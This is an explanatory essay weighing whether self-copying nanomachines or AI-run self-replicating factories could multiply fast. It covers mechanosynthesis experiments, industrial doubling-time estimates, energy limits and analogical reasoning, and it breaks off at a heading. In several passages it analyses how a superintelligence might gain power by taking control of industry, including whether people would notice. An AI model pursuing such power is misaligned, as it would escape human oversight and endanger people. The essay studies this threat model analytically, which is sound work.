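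None of these points proves that rigid nanomachines are impossible. A part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre can hold its position well enough despite thermal motion, as the calculation above shows, and working in a vacuum avoids the drag of water. Jones's argument works better against the claim that diamond-like machines must outperform flesh-like ones. Evolution may have used soft materials because they were easy to improve in small steps, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but softness also has advantages that a designer would want to keep.

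### Fifteen ways to fail

In 2023 another critic considered how a microscopic self-replicator might differ from a living cell, under about fifteen headings, and argued that each difference would make it worse or impossible. Many of the objections concern materials. Metals corrode quickly in such small pieces, and a machine made mostly of iron would soon run short of it, since a lack of iron already limits the growth of many algae and bacteria. The fragments needed to build diamond are so reactive that they would attack any enzyme-like molecule near them, and once a carbon atom is in the lattice, nothing can remove it at a low temperature. The critic also asked how a machine sealed in a diamond shell could grow or divide.

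A second group of arguments concerns the machine's surroundings. Without liquid, the parts would clump together. A vacuum would keep them clean, but every molecule brought in from outside would let in some gas, and pumping that gas out would take more energy than a cell uses.

The critic's central objection is that a machine with rigid arms would still need enzymes, which have to bend to work, to carry out the many specific chemical reactions that capture energy and prepare its raw materials. At ordinary temperatures, enzymes shake too violently for an arm to place anything precisely with one. A machine with enzymes also needs ribosomes to make them, so it is already most of the way to being a cell, and the arms would be redundant, useful mainly for making more arms.

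Readers objected that the list considered one change at a time. For example, a machine powered by electricity or a turning shaft could bring power into a vacuum without letting in fuel molecules. Some of the tools that Freitas, Merkle and others had simulated also looked nothing like enzymes. Another reader questioned the standard of success, arguing that a stiff, dry machine might be worth building even if it copied itself more slowly than a bacterium, as long as it could make things that no bacterium can. Living cells could do the fast copying while the dry machines made the valuable products.

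That last reply is a good one for industry, but it weakens the argument about superintelligence. If the dry machines reproduce slowly or need living cells to feed them, the doubling times of algae no longer apply.

### The attempt to build with diamond

The most serious attempt to test Drexler's ideas was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle started in the early 2000s. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* describes its four-step plan: to show that mechanosynthesis works on diamond, to use it to build complex structures, to run many such operations in parallel, and to build a factory that could copy itself. The collaboration expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

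Nearly all the work was theoretical. titotal examined one representative paper, which simulated a tool for placing carbon atoms on a diamond surface two at a time. The tool was a small carbon cage, a diamondoid in the chemists' sense, with germanium or silicon in place of two corner atoms. The carbon pair was bonded to those two atoms. Carbon bonds less strongly to germanium and silicon than to other carbon, which was supposed to make the pair easier to leave on the surface.

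The simulation first showed that the tools would interfere with each other. Two tools that met face to face would fuse, and a tool that touched the side of another would tear off hydrogen atoms and become useless. So a factory would have to keep its tools well apart.

Putting the pair down was easy. When the tool touched the surface, the pair bonded to the diamond and the energy fell by about 3 electronvolts (eV), the usual unit in this work, equal to 0.16 attojoules. Taking the tool away and leaving the pair behind was harder, because it meant getting over a barrier of about 5 eV, which is more than the energy of one carbon–carbon bond in diamond. A machine can supply that much energy by pulling, but pulling does not determine which bonds break, and tearing the pair back off the diamond took about 1 eV less. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to a wall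 and then ripping your hand away.

In simulations of the pull, the germanium tool left the pair behind one time in five, and the silicon tool never did. The researchers thought the germanium tool's success rate was high enough for a demonstration, but not for manufacturing. A later paper, using a more advanced simulation, reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time. titotal found it odd that the system would always end up in the less favourable state, but did not feel expert enough in that kind of simulation to reject the result.

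Moriarty led the only group that tried any of this in a laboratory. He had criticised the whole approach in a 2004 debate with a proponent. He wrote then that he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip of his microscope, which is close to what Smalley had predicted. He still thought the idea deserved a test, and his project began in 2008.

Moriarty told titotal that ten months of work on diamond produced only a few blurry images. The microscope he used scans a surface with a very fine tip, which has to end in a known arrangement of atoms. On silicon, a researcher can repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that, so the researcher has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat surfaces are also hard to prepare on diamond, whereas heating silicon to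 about 1,200 °C routinely produces them. Without a clear image, nobody could have told whether a carbon pair had arrived on the surface.

The group switched to silicon and did better. It mechanically flipped pairs of silicon atoms back and forth, like a switch, but did not add any atoms. The collaboration seems to have wound down in the early 2010s. In 2023 titotal judged the research "fairly dead" and guessed that, at the current rate of progress, a nanofactory was at least 60 years away, if it was possible at all.

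### What microscopes can build in 2026

titotal's verdict on the research now looks premature. Some of the project's members had carried on in a private firm, the Nanofactory Corporation. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies, according to a scientist's biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Freitas and Merkle are among the many co-authors of three papers in which CBN reported mechanosynthesis on silicon.

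*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid the problem of the unknown tip by reversing the microscope's usual arrangement. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and maps the surface's atoms by measuring a tiny electric current. The CBN version moves a flat-topped piece of silicon over a surface dotted with tall molecules. Each molecule acts as a tip and produces an image of the silicon above it. The operator can also use the molecule as a tool by removing a protective iodine atom from its end, which exposes a reactive pair of carbon atoms.

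The operator lines up a tool with a chosen atom, switches off the voltage and pushes the two surfaces together, a little further each time, until a reaction occurs. In the first experiments, the tool pulled a single hydrogen atom off the silicon in 27 of 28 trials.

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports the next step, adding atoms. The researchers removed two hydrogen atoms from the protective layer on a silicon surface to make a reactive site, then pressed a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms against it. The tool left the pair in the right place in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They arranged nine pairs in the shape of an X, and the pairs stayed in place for days or weeks. They also added a second pair to the first, making a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before.

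These tools closely resemble the one from the diamond project. The core of each is an adamantane cage with one germanium atom in it, and the carbon pair is attached to the germanium. According to calculations, the bond that was supposed to break was slightly stronger than the one that was supposed to hold, but it nearly always broke first. This gives some support to the later diamond simulation that titotal doubted, because it shows that comparing bond energies can be a poor guide to which bond a pull will break. But the gap here was less than a tenth of an electronvolt, compared with a whole electronvolt in the diamond simulation, and the surface was not diamond.

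Preparing the site made a great difference. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that on silicon without a hydrogen layer, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then adapted the tool to do this deliberately, replacing its germanium atom with carbon and shortening the legs that attach it to the surface. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin (−269 °C) and all 100 at 77 kelvin (−196 °C). They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size. When one operation left a stray atom on the surface, they went back and removed it.

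These results weaken Smalley's objections. The tools work without extra fingers to control the neighbouring atoms, and they release the carbon when they should. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article on a website about cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, concludes that fat and sticky fingers are design problems rather than fundamental barriers, at least in these simple cases. The site has an interest in the success of nanotechnology, but the article seems right on this point.

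Other laboratories work with single atoms, mostly by different methods. In 1990, IBM researchers moved xenon atoms across a surface to spell out the company's initials. University groups have since used electrons to knock hydrogen off silicon, placed single phosphorus atoms in the gaps, and built transistors and quantum devices around them. A group at UCLA transferred single gold atoms with a carbon tool in 2023. A British team has built a molecular arm that picks up a molecule and drops it elsewhere, though it runs on changes in acidity rather than mechanical force.

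AI has also begun to operate the microscopes. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that positions individual molecules. *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026) reports that the system spent more than 25 hours moving molecules one at a time into a structure with electronic properties the researchers had chosen in advance.

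This work is still very far from a factory. The largest carbon pattern in the CBN papers contains 18 atoms, and the longest chain contains four. Nobody has made a gear, a bearing or any other working part by mechanosynthesis, or placed carbon atoms on diamond in the way the original project intended. Each tool works once and then has to be replaced by another of the molecules scattered on the surface. The process also makes almost none of its own equipment. Chemists make the tools in flasks, and the microscope, vacuum chamber and liquid helium all come from elsewhere.

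The error rates are also much too high. To build two four-carbon chains side by side, Cowie and colleagues needed four transfers in a row, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. The chance of all four succeeding was therefore about 70%. At 93% per step, a sequence of 100 steps would go perfectly about once in a thousand tries. The silicon-removing tool worked 163 times out of 163 and may be far more reliable, but that record is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2%. One of Drexler's arms contains some four million atoms. A machine placing two atoms at a time would need a failure rate of no more than about one in three million steps to have an even chance of building something that large without errors. It could tolerate a much higher rate if it could quickly find and fix mistakes as it worked.

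Speed is also a problem. At one carbon pair a minute, two million pairs would take almost four years, compared with two seconds at the million operations a second that Drexler assumed for his manipulators.

The experiments also took place in extreme cold. A part at 4 kelvin jiggles less than an eighth as far as the same part at room temperature, by the formula given earlier. The success at 77 kelvin is therefore encouraging, but no one has shown that the reactions would be as reliable in a warm machine.

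### The size of the design space

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* defends nanotechnology against all these objections by arguing that there are so many possible designs that most objections to any one of them can probably be overcome. To rule out everything like Drexler's machines, a critic would in effect have to prove that biology is already close to the best possible in every important respect, and physicists have not reached a consensus that it is.

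On this view, the failure of the diamond project is very weak evidence. The project had a single experimental team, which spent less than a year on diamond, and much less funding than its founders wanted. The CBN results show that some of the same people, with more money and an easier surface, later did on silicon roughly what the project had hoped to do first on diamond. A superintelligence would presumably also try other materials if the first one proved difficult.

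titotal accepts part of this. In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal put the chance that self-copying diamondoid factories are possible at 10% or less, but thought it more than 95% likely that some self-replicator in some material could be more impressive than bacteria. How much more impressive, titotal had no idea.

The reply works well against objections to particular materials. If diamond is too hard to handle or metal corrodes, a designer can use something else. It also refutes Smalley's two objections, because they needed to hold for every possible tool and there are now several counterexamples.

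It is a much weaker reply to the objection from random motion, as a commenter called Muireall explained in the same discussion. The supposed advantage of diamondoid machines is that they are stiff enough to put each atom exactly where it should go, every time. A designer who gives up stiffness to avoid the difficulties of diamond also gives up that advantage. Parts then have to drift into place, each step succeeds only some of the time, and the machine needs other machinery to repair and recycle whatever goes wrong. Such a machine is much more like a cell, so there is less reason to expect it to do far better than one. Some materials may be both stiff enough and easy to work with, and silicon is an obvious candidate, but the large number of possible designs is not evidence that any of them has both properties.

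The problem of getting supplies into a clean interior also remains, but only for some machines. A factory on a laboratory bench can use large pumps and purified chemicals from outside, as the CBN microscope does. A free-living replicator like the one Yudkowsky imagined, which feeds on air and sunlight, would have to carry its own pumps and filters and copy them too. The argument from algae depends on free-living machines, because algae double quickly by living on what they find around them.

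## The view that self-copying factories would be enough

Industry already makes all the machines it uses, including the lathes, steel mills and chip plants that make the others, but it cannot make workers. If robots controlled by AI could do the workers' jobs, industry as a whole would be a self-replicator without mechanosynthesis or any other new science. Some writers think this would give a superintelligence much of the power that Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to get from nanotechnology.

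*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* defends this view with fallbacks. If Drexler's machines are impossible, a designer could still combine biology with large machines. A gram of DNA can store about 215 petabytes, enough for the plans of a great many machines, so a designed species might build power stations as termites build mounds. If that seems too far-fetched, robots and factories could still build more robots and factories. Few people doubt that this is possible, and the disagreement is mostly about how fast they could multiply.

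### Robots that pay for themselves

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe their paper *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) as a rough research note. They expect physical industry to grow in three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises output about tenfold, partly by running firms better and partly because people who have lost office jobs take up manual work. Robots then replace the workers. Nanotechnology comes last. Smaller machines can copy themselves faster, so there is always a reason to shrink them.

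For the robot stage, Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI that can control a robot as well as people control their bodies. One of their methods compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The research note mistakenly prints billions.) If all that output consisted of new buildings and equipment, the sector would match the value of its existing stock in about two years (5.4 / 2.6). Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that very capable AI managers would get two to four times as much out of the same equipment, which cuts the estimate to a year or less.

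Two years is strictly a payback time, not a doubling time. If every new machine immediately started making others, the sector would double in ln 2 (about 0.69) times the payback time, or 17 months, even without better management.

The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, as well as the most productive people do, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

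That figure is too optimistic, because the price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that makes it, which the owner may spread over ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in about a year, so the factory cost included in each robot's price would be ten times as large. Factories also usually take one or two years to build, and building them in weeks would cost far more, if it were possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar judge that these problems raise the doubling time to between one and two years. They then lower it to about one year, because AI would do the engineering and management that people do now.

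These adjustments are large compared with the final estimate, and most are judgements. The main text of the research note gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, all made by human workers, have each doubled in about two years when demand was strong.

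Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up. In many industries, costs halve with every one to five doublings of production, and robots that cost half as much to make can multiply twice as fast. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued, any number of doublings would take less than six years in total.

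Such a series must eventually end, and Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to be the limit. A twentieth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run about 10¹⁴ robots, each using as much power as a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots that existed when they wrote. By the time the population reached that size, the doubling time would have fallen to a few days at their slowest learning rate and a few hours at their middle one. At their fastest, it would have fallen to less than a second, which is absurd and suggests that learning rates from ordinary industries do not hold over such a wide range.

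### What industries buy from one another

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), replaces many of these judgements with government statistics. It uses input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 US industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. His 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

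Let x be a list of what each industry produces in a year. Producing it uses up some goods as materials (Ax), wears out some equipment (Dx), and requires a stock of buildings and machines (Kx). If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

With the best mix of industries, the value of g that solves this equation is the fastest rate at which the economy can grow. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who also designed the self-copying automaton.

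To see how the equation works, suppose an economy has one industry, where each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 5 cents of machinery, and requires 75 cents' worth of machinery to be in place. That leaves 45 cents for new machinery, so the stock of machinery grows at a rate of 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.6 a year, and doubles in about 14 months.

Binder starts by assuming that labour is free, then adds the costs of robots, computers and other things one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years.

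| Costs included so far | Plants run as now | Plants staffed day and night | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output consumed | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder assumes that robots cost $30,000 each and replace workers who cost $30 an hour, so a robot working around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. But the economy still takes about a year to double, because robots are a small part of what it has to copy. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robots make up only 1.4% of output, while construction and machinery make up more than a third. This is a good reason to prefer Davidson and Hadshar's factory estimate to their robot estimate, as they do.

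Metals don't slow growth much either, because mining them is a small part of the economy. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the present size would use up most of what remains. Switching completely to solar or nuclear power, at the costs Binder expects for 2030, would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half.

All these figures are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The real economy has too many services and too few machine tools. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that total output would take several years to double after AI learned to do all human cognitive work. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again. A smaller first investment would slow growth, but far less than proportionally. By Binder's calculation, putting 13% of GDP into automated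 industry would double total output in about five years, and putting in 0.1% would double it in about twelve.

Binder has also looked for ways the economy could grow faster without new technology. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers an economy without the offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments that exist only because people work in industry. It also allows for cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year, and for a return to methods from as early as 1947, when factories used more workers and less equipment. With these changes, the economy could double in four to eight months.

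Delays make it hard to go much faster than that. Suppose machines could produce their own value twice a year, but each new machine took six months to enter service. The growth rate would satisfy g = 2e^(−g/2), which gives g = 1.13 a year. The doubling time would be about seven months, compared with four months without the delay. If the machines were twice as productive but the delay remained, the doubling time would fall only to five months.

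One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Others answered that the factories' owners might want weapons or enormous building projects. The objection somewhat weakens forecasts of an ordinary market economy, but it applies much less to a superintelligence with its own aims, which could have the factories make whatever it wanted.

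The assumption of full automation matters more. Binder points out that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and accepts that they may be right. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought the series showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. That seems fair, because the tables are good evidence about how much equipment production requires but contain no information about whether robots will be able to do every job.

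Binder replies that a few missing skills would matter less than one might think. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers whom robots had replaced could move to those tasks, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. A country that started two years before its rivals would by then have four times their production, including of weapons. This is the main reason to think that factories could give the kind of power usually associated with nanotechnology.

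### A machine shop in a shed

Carl Feynman, an engineer and the son of Richard Feynman, proposed a small self-copying factory called the "Autofac". *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Feynman, 2024) describes it as a metal shed one metre across that would weigh about 50 kilograms. It would contain a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall, a lathe, a milling machine and about ten other tools, all controlled by an AI in a distant data centre. Given a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, the Autofac would build a second shed next to the first and fill it with copies of its own equipment.

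Feynman used the weight and price of machine tools to estimate that one machinist would need about a year to make everything in an ordinary machine shop. A professional machinist agreed. He then made three adjustments:

- The tools would be a fifth of the normal size. If their parts moved at the usual speed, they would have a fifth as far to go and would finish in a fifth of the time.
- The robot would work without sleep or rest, which makes it four times as fast.
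- It would be clumsier than a person, which doubles the time.

The Autofac would therefore copy itself in 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 of a year, or about five weeks. One Autofac would become a thousand in a year and a billion in three.

Most of the advantage comes from shrinking the tools. Feynman compared the Autofac with a full-sized robotic machine shop, which would weigh 6,250 kilograms and copy itself in 25 weeks. If someone started one of each, the Autofacs would together weigh about twice as much as the shops after one year, and 500 times as much after two. Small machines make small products, but the Autofacs could switch to building larger versions of themselves near the end of the growth period. He did not go below a fifth of normal size because ovens and electric motors work poorly at smaller sizes, and because smaller parts would require watchmakers' techniques.

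The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the first step, copying the contents of a machine shop. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* guessed that this would take about five years, even without the electronics, with much of that time spent on repetitive work such as making screws. Feynman's method gives a doubling time of six months if the first step takes five years instead of one.

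### What has to come from outside

A high growth rate is of little use if the replicator depends on parts from outside. The usual example is a factory designed to copy itself on the Moon, from a study NASA sponsored in 1980. According to Freitas and Merkle, it would have weighed 100 tonnes and made a copy in a year. Closure, the ability to make all of its own parts, was important because anything the factory could not make would have to arrive by rocket.

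The designers thought they could reach a closure of 90 to 96% by weight. They called the rest "vitamin parts", which were light items that are difficult to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. At 95% closure, each new factory would need only five tonnes of supplies from Earth, but ten doublings would produce about a thousand factories and require about 5,000 tonnes in total. *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots*, a forum post by a supporter of the general idea, calls the NASA plan overly ambitious.

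Researchers are still trying to increase the closure of such designs. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, considers what alien machines might have left on the Moon and argues that they could have built nuclear reactors from lunar materials.

Feynman's proposal for factories on Earth has the same problem. His Autofacs would at first get nearly all their materials from outside. Once there were enough of them, they would build windmills for electricity and mills to make steel from rock, and each new Autofac would need only a one-kilogram "starter pack" from outside, with parts such as electronics, grinding wheels and tungsten tips. That is about 98% closure by weight, excluding lubricant, but a billion Autofacs would still need a million tonnes of starter packs.

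A commenter objected that weight is the wrong measure. Steel is easy to work with and therefore cheap, while the starter pack contains the parts that take most of the effort to make. Closure would be much lower if measured by price or by the number of people who work on each part.

Real machine shops likewise buy their electronics and their hardest cutting tools. They also buy many things they could make themselves, because the rest of the economy makes them faster. A shop that made everything itself would therefore copy itself more slowly, and one that relied on outside suppliers could not, in the long run, multiply faster than those suppliers did. Five weeks is a reasonable guess for the time needed to copy the steel parts, but not the whole system.

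Binder's estimates largely avoid this problem, because the tables cover the whole economy and so include the industries that make the electronics. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that chip production could double every year along with everything else, since chip plants are very complex and take a long time to equip. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, and that building more plants at once can make up for long waits. But Binder had not examined chips in detail, and thought the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. Another reader suggested that the difficulty might be confined to the most advanced chips.

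### Fruit flies, rats and the size of a replicator

Davidson and Hadshar also use animals to estimate how fast replicators could eventually become. Some bacteria double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar think bacteria may be too simple to grow into an industry. Fruit flies do have brains, and in warm conditions they grow from egg to adult in seven days. A female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so one pair could become about 200 flies in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Rats are stronger and more capable, and their numbers can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks would be a reasonable upper bound on the speed of self-copying robots.

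One reader expected them to call it a lower bound because evolution may have missed faster designs, the same reason Yudkowsky and Soares give for calling cells a lower bound.

Another critic proposed using the flies' speed directly by having an AI design fly-sized organisms that would multiply quickly on cheap feed, then join together into large living robots through something like insect metamorphosis. If the AI started with a thousand flies of one milligram each, or one gram in all, and wanted a billion tonnes of robots, the mass would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁵, which is about 50 doublings. That would take 100 days at two days per doubling, compared with 50 years at the factories' rate of one doubling per year.

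This comparison makes factories look worse than they are, because nobody would start with a gram of factory. A 100-tonne factory would need about 23 doublings to reach a billion tonnes, and the world already makes nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year. But an AI with almost no equipment would need something that multiplies as fast as flies or algae, while one that already ran much of the world's industry could become very powerful with a doubling time of a year. So factories could replace nanotechnology in the argument only if the AI first gained control of much ordinary industry, which people might notice.

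Davidson replied to the critic that larger and more sophisticated organisms take longer to reproduce, and that it was unclear whether a designer could avoid this. He knew of no case of metamorphosis joining millions of animals into one. The flies would also have to do whatever work the economy needed at the time, and real flies cannot take instructions. A supporter of the idea suggested giving them antennae so that a central AI could control each one.

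Freitas and Merkle provide evidence for the pattern Davidson describes. They collected replication times for 126 species and nine artificial replicators, most of them only proposals, and fitted the trend

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4),

where t is the replication time in seconds and M is the mass in kilograms. For a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, this gives about 3,200 seconds, or 53 minutes. For a one-milligram fly it gives six and a half days, close to the seven days a real fly takes to grow up. (Animals with many offspring can double their numbers in less than one generation, as flies do.) For a 100-tonne factory, it gives ten years.

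The designers of NASA's lunar factory expected it to be ten times faster than that. Feynman's 50-kilogram Autofac would take a year and a half by the trend, fifteen times his estimate. A one-kilogram animal would take nearly seven months, whereas Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's 1992 factory would turn out a kilogram of products in about an hour.

It isn't clear that machines should follow the trend. Freitas and Merkle note that replication time also depends on how complicated a machine is and how much of it is supplied ready-made. A robot built from LEGO bricks copied itself far faster than the trend predicts, because it only had to assemble a few finished parts. Freitas and Merkle had also expected machines' replication time to scale with the one-third power of mass, since a smaller arm has less distance to cover. Feynman's argument about small tools implies the same rule, but with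 the one-quarter power, shrinking his tools to a fifth of their size would make them only 3.3 times as fast, instead of five times.

The trend also describes single replicators, not populations of them. If it applied to a whole economy, one with a trillion tonnes of buildings and machines would take more than 3,000 years to double. Economies grow much faster because thousands of factories can expand at once, just as a large colony of bacteria doubles as fast as a small one. Size therefore matters less for self-copying industry than Davidson's reply suggests, although the complexity of what has to be copied still matters.

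Freitas and Merkle themselves side with the critics, and expect artificial replicators to perform at least as well as organisms. They think nanotechnology could be ten to a hundred times more efficient than living things of the same size. However, the assembler they designed would copy itself at least a thousand times more slowly than an organism of its size. They also thought large replicators would make poor investments, because an owner would have to pay skilled operators for two to twenty years before the factory produced anything other than copies of itself. AI would remove most of that cost.

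Flies show that a machine that turns rotting fruit into more flies can multiply at least as fast as they do. They put no limit on how fast a better design could be, but they also don't show that a machine able to smelt metal and make microchips could double in a day. Epoch AI's doubts about growth analogies are partly about this difference between what flies and factories have to do.

### Energy and heat

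A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's post proposed a limit based on physics. A factory that runs on solar panels has to collect enough energy to make the panels for its copy. A panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to collect the energy used to make it, which is about a year for present silicon panels. Even if all the energy from these panels and the new ones went into making more, their number would take about eight months to double, and an economy with other uses for its power would grow more slowly.

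Other readers answered that fusion might replace solar power, and that no law of physics sets the payback time at a year. Duckweed, a small floating plant that runs on sunlight, can double in a couple of days.

Binder later tested this limit by designing a solar power system that uses as little material as possible. Most of the material in a present-day panel protects it for 25 years. In a very fast-growing economy, a panel has to last only long enough to help make its replacements, so Binder designed one to last a single year. It is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. Iron batteries would store energy for the night, and an aluminium line would carry power up to 1,000 kilometres.

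The whole system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Binder then added the energy needed to build the factories that make the system, and the time needed to process the materials and build the factories. This gives a shortest possible doubling time of about 16 days. Shorter power lines would bring it down to about ten days, and slow transport between factories could raise it to a month.

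These figures limit how fast this kind of power supply could double, and the rest of the economy might be slower. Robots and microchips have longer supply chains than plastic film, and Binder did not calculate how fast their production could double. The design also assumes unlimited robot labour and solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale. One of the catalysts in the batteries would have to last a year, but researchers have shown it working for only hundreds of hours. Still, the calculation is a fairly good answer to the payback objection, because the one-year payback time comes from building panels to last rather than from a limit on sunlight.

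It also suggests that nanotechnology might have less of an advantage over ordinary machines than its proponents think. Tiny machines would still need materials to store energy and wires to carry it. According to Binder, an economy built on nanotechnology that moved power across a country would also take weeks to double. One that did all its work where the sunlight fell might double in several days. Some algae double much faster, but they don't generate electricity or send energy elsewhere.

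Replicators that feed on living matter would not depend on sunlight, but they would give off heat. In 2000, Freitas calculated how quickly such microscopic replicators could consume the biosphere. The faster they worked, the more they would warm the planet. He found that they would take about 20 months if they worked slowly enough to warm it by only about 4 °C. At one doubling an hour, copying alone would take only days, so in Freitas's calculation heat matters far more than copying speed.

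Yudkowsky and Soares point out that his figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It depends on how much warming one allows and how much heat the replicators release for each kilogram they process. Replicators that ran hotter would finish sooner, and less efficient ones would take longer with the same warming.

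## What a natural example shows about difficulty

The Sun has released energy by nuclear fusion for more than four billion years. Physicists worked out its main reactions in the late 1930s, yet nobody has built a fusion power station. The Sun showed that fusion was possible, but engineers are still working out how to generate power from it on Earth. Algae likewise show that self-copying machines are possible, but not how to build them.

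### From possible to achievable

A natural example such as an alga shows that at least one arrangement of matter can replicate itself. To estimate how long a different design would take to develop, we also need to know how many trials it would require, how long each would take and how many could run at once. If a design needs 10,000 week-long trials, and 100 laboratories each run one trial at a time, development takes 100 weeks. Another design with the same performance might need ten trials or a million, and we can't infer the number from the alga.

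Natural examples make development easier when a designer can start from them. A genetic engineer who wants an alga to produce a new oil doesn't have to invent ribosomes, because the cell already has them. Designs that differ more from existing cells leave more for the designer to invent.

The history of life on Earth is a poor guide to how easily self-copying machinery arises. Life appeared within about a billion years of the Earth's formation, which might suggest that this is easy. But anyone considering the evidence must live on a planet where life appeared, even if only one planet in a trillion trillion produced it.

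A trait that evolved several times is better evidence about difficulty than one that evolved once. Powered flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, so it was probably not a fluke. But all known cells descend from a common ancestor that already had ribosomes, so their ribosomes count as only one example.

### Which similarities matter

Anyone who uses algae to infer more than that something is possible is arguing by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such arguments. If one thing (the source) is known to resemble another (the target) in some ways, and the source has a further feature, then the target plausibly has that feature too.

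Philosophers have never found an acceptable rule for telling good arguments of this form from bad ones. Counting similarities doesn't work, because some are irrelevant and others weaken the argument. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. That made it less like Antarctica, but it strengthens the argument for life in that period, because cold makes life harder.

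In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good argument by analogy. The source and target must be observably similar, the similarities must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and no essential part of the cause may be known to be missing from the target. In his encyclopedia article, Paul Bartha calls these conditions somewhat too strict and replaces them with two. The source must have a clear connection between the shared features and the inferred one, and no critical difference may prevent that connection from holding in the target. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion being drawn.

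Suppose the conclusion is that a stiff, dry replicator could double as fast as an alga. The table lists some of the main things that help algae grow quickly.

| What helps an alga | Would a stiff, dry replicator have it? |
|---|---|
| Small size, so food and light have a short way to travel | Yes |
| Thousands of ribosomes working at once | Yes, if it had many arms |
| Parts that drift into place and assemble themselves | No, arms would have to place them |
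| Dissolved food that enters through a wet membrane | No, pumps and filters would have to keep the interior clean |

The last two differences look critical, because they would give the machine more equipment to copy. A proponent can answer that arms performing a million operations a second would more than make up for this. That may be true, but the argument rests on Drexler's calculations, and the existence of algae does not support it. An alga with a few rewritten genes passes the test much more easily, because it keeps nearly everything that makes the original grow.

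A weak analogy can still be a good reason to investigate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes arguments that make a conclusion probable from those that only show it is worth taking seriously. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity he produced in his laboratory. Pointed metal attracted that electricity, so he suggested that it might also attract lightning and proposed an experiment to test this. The example of living cells gives at least as much reason to take nanotechnology seriously.

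### Hanson and Yudkowsky on analogy

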